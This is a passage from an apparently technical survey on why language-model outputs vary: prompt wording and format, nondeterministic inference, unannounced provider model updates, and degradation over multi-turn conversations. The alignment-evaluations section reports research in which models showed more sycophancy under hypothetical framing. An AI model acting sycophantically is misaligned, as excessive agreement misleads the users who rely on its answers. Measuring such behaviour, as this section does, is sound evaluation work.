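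The requested answer format can also change how well a model performs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), fine-tuned models appeared to be 3 points worse than the base model at commonsense questions. When the researchers repeated the same 300 questions and asked for only a letter, the fine-tuned models scored 1.7 points higher than the base model, and the researchers withdrew their claim. But on logic questions, the letter-only format reduced the base model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

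### Clinical questions

Whether a change of form counts as an error depends on how the answer will be used. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) gives an example. A prompt describes a 72-year-old smoker and asks for a diagnosis in JSON, a format that labels each item with a key, using the keys "answer" and "explanation". With the original prompt, the model correctly names chronic obstructive pulmonary disease under "answer". After a change to the prompt's vocabulary, it names the same disease, but under the key "My answer is". A doctor would find the right diagnosis, but hospital software looking for "answer" would find nothing. After a change to the prompt's sentence structure, the model names a different disease, which is wrong for both the doctor and the software.

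Alkaeed tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models on samples of 100 exam questions. One set of variants replaced medical terms with synonyms, such as "pyrexia" for "fever", and another changed the sentence structure. The share of GPT-3.5's responses that were valid fell from 99.2% to 96.1% with synonyms and to 94.2% with new structure. Among the valid responses, the share that followed the instructions fell from 98.9% to 95.1% with synonyms and to 93.3% with new structure. The drops were similar for the other models.

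Alkaeed concludes that even minor rewording can change clinical advice. The diagnosis example illustrates this, but the measurements are weak evidence of how often it happens. Some only compare the general similarity of two texts, and Alkaeed acknowledges that such measures can miss a negation or the stage of a disease. Some variants also change the meaning. For example, one suggested replacement for "auscultation", which means listening to the body, is "stethoscope". Two of the medical models, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT, are of a type that doesn't normally write free text, so their high scores for following instructions are hard to interpret.

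### Alignment evaluations

Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as intended. In mid-2026, participants in an AI safety training programme spent five days studying how much the results of such evaluations depend on prompt wording. They tested 14 models for honesty, attempts at persuasion and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). GPT-4o-mini wrote 26 variations of each base prompt, with changes such as typos, a different tone or a hypothetical framing. The group ran each base prompt 20 times and each variation four times, and LLM judges scored the responses.

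The results were noisy, and the effect of a variation differed across models and tests. More capable models weren't consistently more stable, and deeper wording changes didn't have larger effects than typos or formatting changes. Many scores were close to the minimum or maximum, which left little room for change in one direction.

The design could detect only large effects. The honesty and persuasion tests had two base prompts each, and the sycophancy test had three. With four yes-or-no results for each of two prompts, the standard error of a model's score can reach 18 percentage points. Two prompts also can't represent all the situations in which a model might be dishonest.

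One consistent effect was that presenting the situation as hypothetical increased sycophancy. The increase was smaller in more capable models, although a few weaker Llama models accounted for much of that trend. With so many combinations of test and variation, one may stand out by chance. A hypothetical question may also be a different task, since people too may answer more freely when nothing real is at stake. In that case, the effect isn't prompt sensitivity in the strict sense.

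*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used a larger set of prompts and found a steadier result. It studies dilemmas such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. The researchers paraphrased 262 prompts and ran each paraphrase four times. None of the four models showed a statistically reliable change in how often it put the dog, or its counterpart in the other dilemmas, first. The paraphrases were straightforward, without the changes of tone and framing in the training-programme project.

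### Reducing the sensitivity that remains

Seleznyov and colleagues compared several remedies on eight open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They measured the range in accuracy across ten formats and used a prompt with two solved examples as the baseline.

| Method | How it works | Result against the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | Corrects each label's probability for its average over a batch of items | Smaller range on six models; higher accuracy on all eight |
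| Template ensemble | Averages each label's probability over several formats | Smaller range on four models; lower accuracy |
| Sensitivity-aware decoding | Penalises labels whose probability varies when random tokens in the prompt change | Lowest average rank for prediction quality |
| Fine-tuning on varied formats | Trains a small set of added weights on examples in different formats | Smaller range on one model, larger on another; much higher accuracy |

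For item xᵢ in a batch of B items, batch calibration chooses the label y with the highest value of

log p(y | xᵢ) − (1/B) Σⱼ log p(y | xⱼ)

If a new wording doubles the probability of "Other" for every item, both terms rise by the same amount and the effect cancels. But the subtraction also penalizes labels that really are common. When Seleznyov and colleagues gave 90% of the items the same label, batch calibration's performance fell more than any other method's. In a survey where "Other" is correct for only 3% of responses, batch calibration could inflate that category.

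Most of these methods need the model's probabilities or weights, which commercial providers don't always make available. Majority voting, which needs neither, runs each item with several formats and keeps the most frequent answer. On ten tasks, this reduced the average range from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, with no loss of accuracy. Both models were already far more stable than Llama-3.1-8B, whose range was 16.1 points, although their range on individual tasks could still reach 8 to 10 points. One poor format affects a vote less than it affects an average, but each additional format requires another model call.

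A researcher can also search for a more stable prompt. The method in *Beyond Magic Words* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and looks for prompts whose paraphrases also perform well.

Developers can address prompt sensitivity in training. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) trained four models with up to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets from tasks not used in training. Training with several templates per dataset helped the smaller models most. For Llama-3.2-1B, using one template per training batch raised the score on the worst template from 0.21 to 0.36, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures overlap with the reference answer.

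Two more elaborate methods rarely did better. PPCL penalises differences in output probabilities between equivalent prompts, and CoIN pulls the internal vectors of equivalent prompts together. Both improved the quantity they targeted during training, but the benefit didn't carry over to new tasks. With every method, the gap between the best and worst templates remained at 40% to 57% of performance.

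Sadrieh's thesis traces part of the difficulty to conflicting training signals. Training adjusts each weight according to a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error. In Llama-3.2-1B, at least two templates called for opposite changes to 57% of the weights. Sadrieh's method Prompt-TIES handles the conflict in four steps:

1. Compute a separate gradient for each template.
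2. Set the smallest 20% of the values in each gradient to zero.
3. For each weight, add up the remaining values and note whether the sum is positive or negative.
4. Average only the values with the same sign as the sum.

If three templates give a weight the values +3, +2 and −4, the ordinary average is about 0.3. The sum is positive, so Prompt-TIES discards the −4 and averages the other two to get 2.5. A variant, Prompt-DARE, removes a random 20% of the values in step 2 and scales up the rest.

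On the two smallest models, both methods roughly halved the variance across templates for individual items, counting only items the model could solve under at least one template. They had no such advantage on the two 8-billion-parameter models, where Sadrieh trained only a small set of added weights. They also did little to narrow the gap between the best and worst templates.

Sadrieh also read the smaller Llama model's answers to six two-choice questions on which ordinary multi-template training had left it especially inconsistent. The model always gave one of the two permitted answers, so the inconsistency came from its choices and not from the scoring. After training with Prompt-TIES, it answered four of the six questions the same way under every template, though one of those four answers was wrong.

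## Random variation and model updates by the provider

Answers can change even when the researcher edits nothing. The model may answer an identical request differently by chance, or the provider may replace the model or alter how it runs. Either could explain the growing "Other" category in the occupation-coding example.

### Sampling and seeds

Some disagreement between runs is normal whenever the temperature is above 0. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put opinion-poll questions to GPT-3.5 twice at a temperature of 0.1. The two runs disagreed on 2.8% of the questions for the March 2023 version and on 7.0% for the June version.

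Some services let users set a seed, a starting number that makes the random-number generator repeat its draws. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the sampling but not the numerical differences between runs. Suppose the seed produces a draw of 0.62, and the software answers "Other" whenever the draw is below that label's probability. If the model computes that probability as 0.63 in one run and 0.61 in the next, the answer changes even though the seed is the same.

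### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical output

At temperature 0, the model does not choose tokens at random, but the token scores can still vary slightly between runs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this to the order in which the computer adds numbers.

1. Computers round after each addition. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 23.4 comes to 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. The order of additions therefore matters: in ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Adding the same eight numbers in different orders produced 102 different sums.
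2. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the service is.
3. The low-level programs that do the arithmetic, known as kernels, choose the order of additions partly by batch size. In a large batch, each processor core can add up all the numbers for one request. In a small batch that would leave cores idle, so the kernel splits one request's numbers among several cores and then combines the partial sums.
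4. The same request can therefore get slightly different token scores depending on the batch it lands in. If two tokens are nearly tied, the other one may come out ahead, and the model then continues from a different text.

A model's output can depend on which other requests the server processes in the same batch. Users cannot see or control those requests, so the output looks random to them, but the server would normally give the same output if it received exactly the same batch again. Another common explanation is that parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order and might add their results in that order. However, when Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, the results were identical.

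To measure the effect, the company asked Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 distinct responses, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

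The figure of 80 overstates the risk for a pipeline that reads only a short label, because each text was 1,000 tokens long and counted as distinct if a single token differed. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which changing the batch altered the model's tool call in only 2 of 188 cases. But across all the paper's tests, changing only the other requests in the batch left the full text identical in only 53% of comparisons. A reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens before its label is closer to the long-text case.

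Qi and colleagues also found an exception to the claim that identical batches give identical results. On one type of Nvidia processor, a default software component produced different outputs even when the server handled one request at a time. At the 280th step, one token's score fell from 24.625 to 24.5, which put another token ahead.

Prompt caching is another source of variation. When several requests begin with the same text, a server can store its intermediate results for that text and reuse them. This changes how many tokens the model processes at once, which changes the order in which it adds numbers. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolated the effect by sending requests one at a time at temperature 0, using 80 tasks in which an agent calls tools over several turns. With caching off, repeated runs matched in every token. For Qwen2.5-7B, turning caching on changed the course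 of 37.4% of episodes with 16-bit weights and 82.5% with weights compressed to 4 bits. In a separate test on school mathematics, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable change in overall accuracy.

A cache is state that the history hₜ does not include, because the cache's contents depend on which requests the server handled earlier. Giving each item a fresh context doesn't rule out cache effects, since the items still share the same opening instructions. However, the study tested only open-source serving software, and its agent episodes ran for about ten requests, over which a small difference could grow, so effects on single labels should be smaller.

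Numerical variation also matters at temperatures above 0. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) recorded token probabilities from four models while varying the number of other requests running at the same time. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 barely moved. In a labelling task, the variation would therefore mostly affect borderline items.

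Researchers who run an open model on their own hardware can remove most of this variation, but the model then runs more slowly. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two batch-invariant versions. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that such slowdowns may be why deterministic inference is largely confined to debugging and verification. Qi and colleagues reduce the slowdown by fixing the shape of the batch instead of rewriting the kernels. Their faster method added less than 1% to the running time of ordinary batching, but it guarantees identical output only while the batch size, hardware and software stay the same. Customers of a commercial API usually control none of these.

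### What a model name refers to

Providers also change the models themselves. A model's name does not reliably show whether it is a fixed snapshot or a movable alias. Under Anthropic's current rules, claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot although it has no date, while the similar-looking claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias. Anthropic says that, starting with the 4.6 generation, it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name and gives each new version a new name. For older aliases, Anthropic's *Get a Model* describes a request that returns the version an alias currently points to.

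The new convention has already caused confusion. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), a study of how earlier answers affect LLM judgments, warns that claude-sonnet-4-6 might in future point to a model that has been updated without notice. Anthropic's documentation rules this out, although outsiders cannot check this.

OpenAI describes snapshots as a way to lock in a version of a model so that its behaviour stays consistent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists only the undated name gpt-6-astra under snapshots and aliases, so users of that model have no dated version to choose. OpenAI does change the model behind some other names. The alias chat-latest follows the model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* records an update to it on August 6, 2026, and OpenAI updated it again on October 7. On May 28, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API without changing the model's name.

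In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) compared the documentation of nine providers. All nine offer model names with a date or version number, but only five document a snapshot that users can select, and only two publish a list of which snapshot each alias points to. Google's auto-updated Gemini alias always refers to the latest stable model. DeepSeek used the name deepseek-chat for ten successive releases over nineteen months. No provider gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one described in the provider's safety evaluations.

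A system fingerprint is a code returned with an answer that helps users notice changes in the system behind a model name, but only if the pipeline saves it with each answer. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI introduced the fingerprint alongside its seed setting and warned that identical requests might still give slightly different outputs. Temkit recorded fingerprints for GPT-4.1 Nano and DeepSeek, but only on May 26, 2026. The OpenAI data came from mid-March, so that fingerprint cannot show which configuration produced those data.

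Routing, in which the provider or an intermediary decides which model or server handles each request, is harder to observe. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that discloses this decision in its responses. The choice of host also matters. Together AI and Groq both serve the open model gpt-oss-120b, but only Together AI states the numerical precision it uses. By default, Microsoft's Azure service adds a content filter that OpenAI's own API does not have.

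Providers eventually retire even fixed snapshots. A customer's forum post, *Clarification needed*, quotes an OpenAI notice that the August 2025 snapshots of GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano will shut down on December 10, 2026. Researchers who used one of these snapshots for a quarterly survey from its release could complete about five rounds before the shutdown. Retirement dates also differ between hosts. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until September 10.

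### The ChatGPT study of 2023

The best-known study of model updates compares the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the study's first version, Chen and colleagues asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, and many readers concluded that the model had lost ability.

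However, all 500 numbers were prime. The critique *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* repeated the test with 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". A change in the default guess had therefore looked like a collapse in mathematical ability. The critique distinguishes capability, which a model acquires in expensive initial training, from behaviour, which fine-tuning can change cheaply and often.

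Chen and colleagues then revised the study to include equal numbers of primes and composites. The table shows selected results for GPT-4.

| Test | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Primes and composites, with a request to reason step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Primes and composites, without that request | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Generated code that ran and passed its tests | 52% | 10% |
| Same code after removing non-code text | 52% | 70% |
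| Opinion-poll questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |

The June score on the number test is about what a model would get by always answering "composite". The March version did much better, which could be because many of the composites were easy to recognise. Chen and colleagues drew them at random from 1,000 to 20,000, where about four in five composites are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The critics excluded every number with a factor below 30, which may explain why they found that the March version merely guessed.

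The decline came mainly from a change in how GPT-4 responded to the request to reason. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. The request had raised accuracy by 24 points in March but made almost no difference in June. A different prompt might have restored the reasoning. The fall in working code had even less to do with ability, because the June version had started to wrap its code in formatting marks. With those marks removed, the share of working code rose by 18 points instead of falling by 42.

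If only the model's behaviour has changed, a new prompt or a better rule for extracting answers may restore performance, but neither will bring back a lost capability. In both cases, if a pipeline had used the alias with the same prompt from March to June, its March and June data would not have been comparable.

Total scores can understate such a break. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. On the opinion polls, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers differed between the two versions. When Chen and colleagues ran the same version twice, only 2.8% and 7.0% differed.

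### Tracking unannounced changes

Chen and colleagues compared snapshots that OpenAI had labelled as different. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for changes that providers had not announced. They monitored 189 endpoints, each a single model from one provider, for over four months. Every hour, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the log probabilities of the most likely first tokens.

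These values fluctuate even when the model stays the same, so the researchers compared averages. For each token i, they calculated the mean log probability over two adjacent windows of 24 measurements, āᵢ and āᵢ′, and then averaged the differences over all n tokens:

S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ − āᵢ′|

They flagged a change only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1 corresponds to a typical token becoming about 2.7 times more or less probable.

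This strict test still found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with openly published weights, where users might expect the most stability. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2 per endpoint per year. The test detected none across 19 OpenAI endpoints. However, those endpoints were tracked for a combined 6.9 years, so even a true rate of 0.4 changes per endpoint per year could plausibly have produced no detections.

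No provider confirmed a specific change. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The method cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware or software, and a shift in the response to "x" doesn't show how many labels in a survey would change. The method also works only on endpoints that return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, 23% of the working endpoints did.

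### When a new model continues an old conversation

When a model is replaced between two separate requests, the new model starts from the same context the old one would have had, but when it is replaced mid-conversation, the new model continues from answers the old one wrote. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, measured the effect of switching mid-conversation with nine models from several providers.

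They tested every ordered pair. In the condition A→B, model A writes all the answers except the last, and model B writes the last one. The baseline is B→B, where B writes the whole conversation. For each conversation e, the effect of the switch is the difference in score:

δ(e) = s(A→B, e) − s(B→B, e)

The effect for the pair is the average of δ over 200 conversations. Because both scores come from the same conversation, differences in difficulty between conversations largely cancel out. The researchers estimated the uncertainty with a paired bootstrap. They drew 200 conversations at random with replacement, kept each pair of scores together, recalculated the average, and repeated this 1,000 times. They counted an effect as significant if the 95% interval excluded zero.

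One test, CoQA, has the model answer ten successive questions about a passage and scores the last answer by its word overlap with a reference answer. The other, Multi-IF, adds instructions over three turns and counts a conversation as successful only if the model has followed all of them.

| | CoQA | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| Significant effects among 72 switches | 16 | 18 |
| Largest loss | 4.5 points (GPT-5 nano → DeepSeek-V3.2) | 7.6 points (GPT-5 nano → Claude Haiku 4.5) |
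| Largest gain | 4.2 points (Gemini 3 Flash → GPT-5 nano) | 13.1 points (Claude Sonnet 4.5 → GPT-5 nano) |

Chance alone would make about four of the 72 effects significant. The CoQA losses are notable because the passage stayed in the context, so the final model could have reread it and ignored the earlier answers. Khraishi and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes stays consistent with those answers instead. The large gains on Multi-IF are harder to interpret because the score also reflects how well the first model followed the early instructions. GPT-5 nano may score higher partly because a stronger model handled those instructions.

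Switching between GPT-5 models mid-conversation had almost no effect on CoQA scores, but on Multi-IF, GPT-5 nano gained about 10 points when GPT-5 mini or GPT-5.2 had written the earlier answers. Switching models can therefore change performance even within one provider's model family.

Khraishi and colleagues also fitted a simple additive model, Δ(A→B) = μ + α(A) + β(B) + ε, in which Δ is the average effect for a pair and μ is the average over all pairs. α(A) describes how model A's history affects other models, β(B) describes how model B reacts to other models' histories, and ε is the residual. This additive model accounted for 70% of the variance on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF.

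Some of that regularity may come from the design. All eight effects for a given final model are measured against the same baseline run, so a model that happened to do badly in that run would appear to benefit from every other model's history. This chance variation would affect β but largely cancel out of α. Consistent with this explanation, the estimates of β had a correlation of only about 0.2 between the two tests, compared with 0.6 for α. The low correlation for β may also reflect models reacting differently to different tasks.

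## How a model's earlier answers affect its later ones

When Khraishi and colleagues switched models mid-conversation, the new model's score depended partly on answers another model had written. A model's own earlier answers can affect it in the same way, because each answer stays in the history. A wrong guess in the second reply is still part of the input when the model writes its tenth.

Conversations also often differ from single requests in that the user reveals the task bit by bit. Suppose a researcher explains a coding scheme over five messages, and the model codes some sample responses after each one. If the final codes are poor, the model may be sticking to its first attempts, or it may be failing to combine rules from separate messages. Deleting the model's replies from the history would help only in the first case.

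### Giving a model the task in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured the two effects together. They took tasks with known answers and split each instruction into shards, short messages that each contain one piece of information. In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to have 60. Eight melt per hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. The main experiment presented each task in three ways:

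- FULL: the original text in one message.
- CONCAT: all the shards in one message, as a list.
- SHARDED: at most one new shard per turn, starting with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" The model replies after each message.

In the SHARDED condition, a model that has been given Jay's speed and target, but not the detail about melting, may answer "three hours". When the user then mentions the melting, the model's input includes that earlier answer.

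The experiment covered 15 models and six kinds of task: writing code, database queries, calls to other software, school mathematics, table captions and summaries. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user and chose which shard to reveal next. Each SHARDED conversation received the score of its best answer, so the model could have several attempts, compared with one in FULL. Even so, every model did worse on every task when the instruction came in pieces.

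Laban and colleagues state the size of the loss in more than one way:

- The 39% in the abstract is a relative drop. It comes from dividing each model's SHARDED score by its FULL score on each task and averaging the results.
- A figure of 35% appears in a caption in the 2025 preprint. The published version has 39% in its place.
- The introduction describes a fall from 90% to 65%, which is 25 percentage points, or 28% in relative terms. The detailed results don't reproduce these numbers. On the four tasks with right or wrong answers, the 15 models average about 84% in FULL and 49% in SHARDED.

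The 39% is therefore the figure to cite, as a relative loss.

CONCAT scores averaged 95.1% of FULL scores, so rewording the instruction as shards lowered scores only slightly. Some of that agreement results from selection, because the researchers had discarded any instruction whose CONCAT score was below 80% of its FULL score. Still, the remaining instructions contained enough information to solve the task, and the models usually solved it when they received all the shards together.

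### Aptitude and unreliability

Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times per condition at a temperature of 1. From the ten scores S, each between 0 and 100, they calculated two measures besides the average:

Aptitude = percentile₉₀(S)

Unreliability = percentile₉₀(S) − percentile₁₀(S)

Aptitude is how well a model scores on its good runs, and unreliability is the gap between its scores on good and bad runs. Aptitude fell by about 16% on average from FULL to SHARDED, while unreliability rose by 112%. A model's good and bad SHARDED runs on the same instruction differed by about 50 points. Laban and colleagues conclude that models mainly become less reliable, rather than less able.

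On tasks with right or wrong answers, the definitions of aptitude and unreliability favour that conclusion. If a model solves a problem in three runs out of ten, its 90th percentile score is 100 and its 10th percentile score is 0. A fall from ten successes to three therefore leaves aptitude at 100 and appears only as unreliability. The result does show that the models could still solve many of the problems some of the time, but someone who runs each conversation once is still less likely to get a correct answer.

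Lowering the temperature to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points in FULL, but about 30 points remained in SHARDED, even when the simulated user also ran at temperature 0. A one-token difference in an early reply can change the user's next message and everything that follows, so the small numerical variations that occur at temperature 0 can have larger effects in SHARDED.

### Which tasks suffer

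In the code and mathematics conversations, Laban and colleagues found that models scored 30.9 on average when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when their first attempt came in the last fifth. Correct programs were also 27% longer in SHARDED than in FULL, which suggests that they contained leftovers from earlier attempts. Both findings fit the idea that premature answers mislead the model later, but they are correlations, and the conversations with early answers may have involved different problems.

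On one task, translation, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did as well when they received a document two sentences at a time as when they received it whole. New sentences rarely change the right translation of earlier ones, whereas the detail about the melting snowballs changes the whole answer. Coding a list of survey responses is more like translation, because each response is complete in itself. The 39% loss is therefore weak evidence about a pipeline that sends complete items through one conversation, although earlier verdicts can bias later ones in other ways. It is more relevant to a researcher who keeps adding rules to the coding scheme during the conversation.

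Newer models still lose accuracy. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) simulated users who also correct earlier details and switch tasks. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on school mathematics, but only from 86% to 80% on 50 real programming tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on the programming tasks fell from 86% to 84%, a difference of one task. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports a gap between FULL and SHARDED in question answering as well, whether or not the system retrieves documents for the model.

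### Replacing the model's earlier answers

SHARDED differs from CONCAT both in how the information arrives and in whether the model's own replies are in the context. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that leaving out the replies partly restored performance on sharded mathematics problems. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested the effect of the replies on all six tasks. They took finished SHARDED conversations, kept the user's messages u₁ to uₖ, and replaced every reply a except the last:

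Original: u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, …, uₖ

Edited: u₁, N, u₂, N, …, uₖ

N is the fixed text "Acknowledged." The model then wrote a new final answer. The edited version still presents the task in pieces, so any difference in the final score comes from the replies or from chance.

The study tested five models at temperature 0 on 627 of Laban and colleagues' instructions and scored only the final answer, from 0 to 1. From FULL to SHARDED, the average score fell by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 had the highest FULL score but not the smallest loss.

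Across 2,973 conversations, the placeholder raised the average score from 0.550 to 0.577. This gain of 0.027 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.041) is about a seventh of the five models' average loss of 0.186. The placeholder also deletes replies that were helping, so the remaining six sevenths can't be attributed to receiving the task in pieces.

The placeholder's effect varied widely by task and model. On tasks that involved writing calls to other software, it raised the score by 0.223, and all five models improved. On code-writing tasks, it lowered the score by 0.133, perhaps because the deleted replies contained usable drafts. Across all tasks, DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.149 on average, while the other four models' scores rose.

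"Acknowledged." is also much shorter than a normal reply, and a shorter context might help by itself. To test this, Li and colleagues repeated the word until each placeholder had as many words as the reply it replaced. On 264 conversations, the short version raised the score by 0.069 and the long version by 0.068. The content of the replies therefore seems to matter more than their length, although the long placeholders matched the originals in word count, not token count.

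### Why the same edit both rescues and harms

On the four tasks with right or wrong answers, the placeholder turned 303 of 595 failed conversations (50.9%) into successes and 195 of 1,329 successful ones (14.7%) into failures. Comparing these percentages overstates the benefit, because there were more than twice as many successes as failures to begin with. The net gain was 108 conversations out of 1,924, or 5.6 percentage points. If the same two rates held elsewhere, deleting the replies would cause more failures than it fixed for any model that already succeeded in more than about 78% of its conversations.

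The replay method may itself cause some harm, because the user's recorded messages sometimes respond to what the model said. For example, if the model asked a question and the user answered "yes", replacing the question with "Acknowledged." leaves a reply that means little and that a real user would not have written.

Chance also accounts for some of the changes. Li and colleagues checked for this in 40 Qwen3-14B conversations, chosen because the model had done worse in SHARDED than in FULL. Runs with the placeholder scored 0.358 higher than reruns with the original history, so the replies had lowered the scores in these conversations. The study has no such control for the 195 successful conversations that became failures, some of which might have failed on a second try anyway.

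### Editing one answer at a time

Li and colleagues then tried to identify which individual replies had made the final answer worse. They chose 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse in SHARDED than in FULL. In each conversation, they took every reply before the last in turn, replaced it with the placeholder, let the model rewrite all its later replies to the same user messages, and scored the new final answer.

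In 151 of the 237 conversations (63.7%), at least one such edit improved the score, and in 100 of those, several edits did. Among the conversations whose answers were either right or wrong, 48.4% had an edit that turned a wrong answer into a right one. Averaged over conversations, 57.6% of edits made no difference, 31.5% helped and 10.8% made the result worse.

The 63.7% figure should be read with caution because each conversation had about six edits, each of which gave it another chance to improve. If regenerating the later replies were enough to rescue a failed conversation one time in ten, six attempts would rescue 47% of them. A control on 219 edits to Qwen3-14B conversations suggests that chance doesn't explain all of the improvement. Compared with reruns that kept the original reply, 57 edits improved the score, 127 left it unchanged and 35 lowered it, for an average gain of 0.085.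 When the researchers reran 60 of the strongest edits twice more, only 43 had the same kind of effect (helping, hurting or doing nothing) in all three runs.

The correlation between the effect of replacing a reply and its distance from the final message was almost exactly zero, so the most recent answer was not especially likely to be the harmful one. Li and colleagues also looked for internal measures in Qwen3-14B that would identify harmful replies. The model's attention to a reply did not distinguish replies whose removal helped from those whose removal changed nothing, and no other internal measure worked across all the tasks they examined. Their method can identify a harmful reply only when the correct answer is known, so a pipeline can't yet use it to decide which replies to delete.

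### Do models misread the user?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, offer a rival explanation. In their view, models can still solve the task but misunderstand what the user wants. They write the probability of a response R, given the conversation C, as a sum over possible intentions I:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) · P(I | C)

The first factor is the ability to carry out a known intention, and the second is the ability to infer that intention from the conversation. The argument has four steps:

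1. The first factor stays about the same in a long conversation, because the task is no harder.
2. The second factor falls, because users write short, ambiguous fragments. A model may take a user's next remark as approval of its last answer when the user meant to correct it.
3. Faced with ambiguity, a model assumes what an average user would mean.
4. A larger or better-trained model only becomes better at guessing for the average user, so neither scale nor training alone can close the gap.

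To test this, Liu and colleagues placed a second model, the mediator, between the user and the assistant. The mediator rewrites the conversation as one complete request, following rules that another model derived from earlier failures and successes. GPT-5.2's reported average over four tasks fell from 92.7% in FULL to 48.5% in SHARDED and rose to 72.6% with the mediator, although its four FULL scores average 91.1%. GPT-4o-mini and a reasoning version of DeepSeek V3.2 also regained 20 to 21 points with the mediator.

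Liu and colleagues also tested whether the models had merely forgotten earlier details. Helping GPT-4o-mini recall them was evidently not enough. A summary of the conversation raised its SHARDED score only from 53.6% to 54.7%, and a memory system that stores and retrieves facts raised it to 56.5%, compared with 73.9% for the mediator.

But besides clarifying the user's intention, the mediator removes earlier answers from the assistant's context, because the assistant receives only the rewritten request. Under one of the published rules, the mediator must take details only from the user and ignore the AI's responses. The improvement is therefore just as consistent with the earlier answers having been the problem.

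The theory also fits the benchmark poorly. Liu and colleagues argue that essential information is missing from the conversation, but by the last turn of an unsolved SHARDED conversation, the user has revealed every shard. Models solve most of these problems when they get the same shards in one message. A weaker version of the theory could still be true, in which an early answer contains a guess about what the user wants and the model later treats that guess as something the user has accepted. Misjudged intent would then be one way that earlier answers make later ones worse, and the two explanations would be compatible.

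### Training models to cope with their own history

Evidence has gone against the claim that training alone can't close the gap. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) used two stages of training on five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

1. The model learns from example conversations to hold back while information is missing, to ask for specific details, and to answer once it has everything. The final answers in these examples are the model's own correct answers to the same problems in CONCAT form.
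2. The original model, acting as teacher, sees a problem in CONCAT form. The model in training, the student, sees it in SHARDED form, including the replies it has just written itself. Training then brings the student's token probabilities for the final answer closer to the teacher's.

The second stage minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence, averaged over the tokens of the final answer. For teacher probabilities p and student probabilities q, with m = (p + q)/2, it is

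D(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

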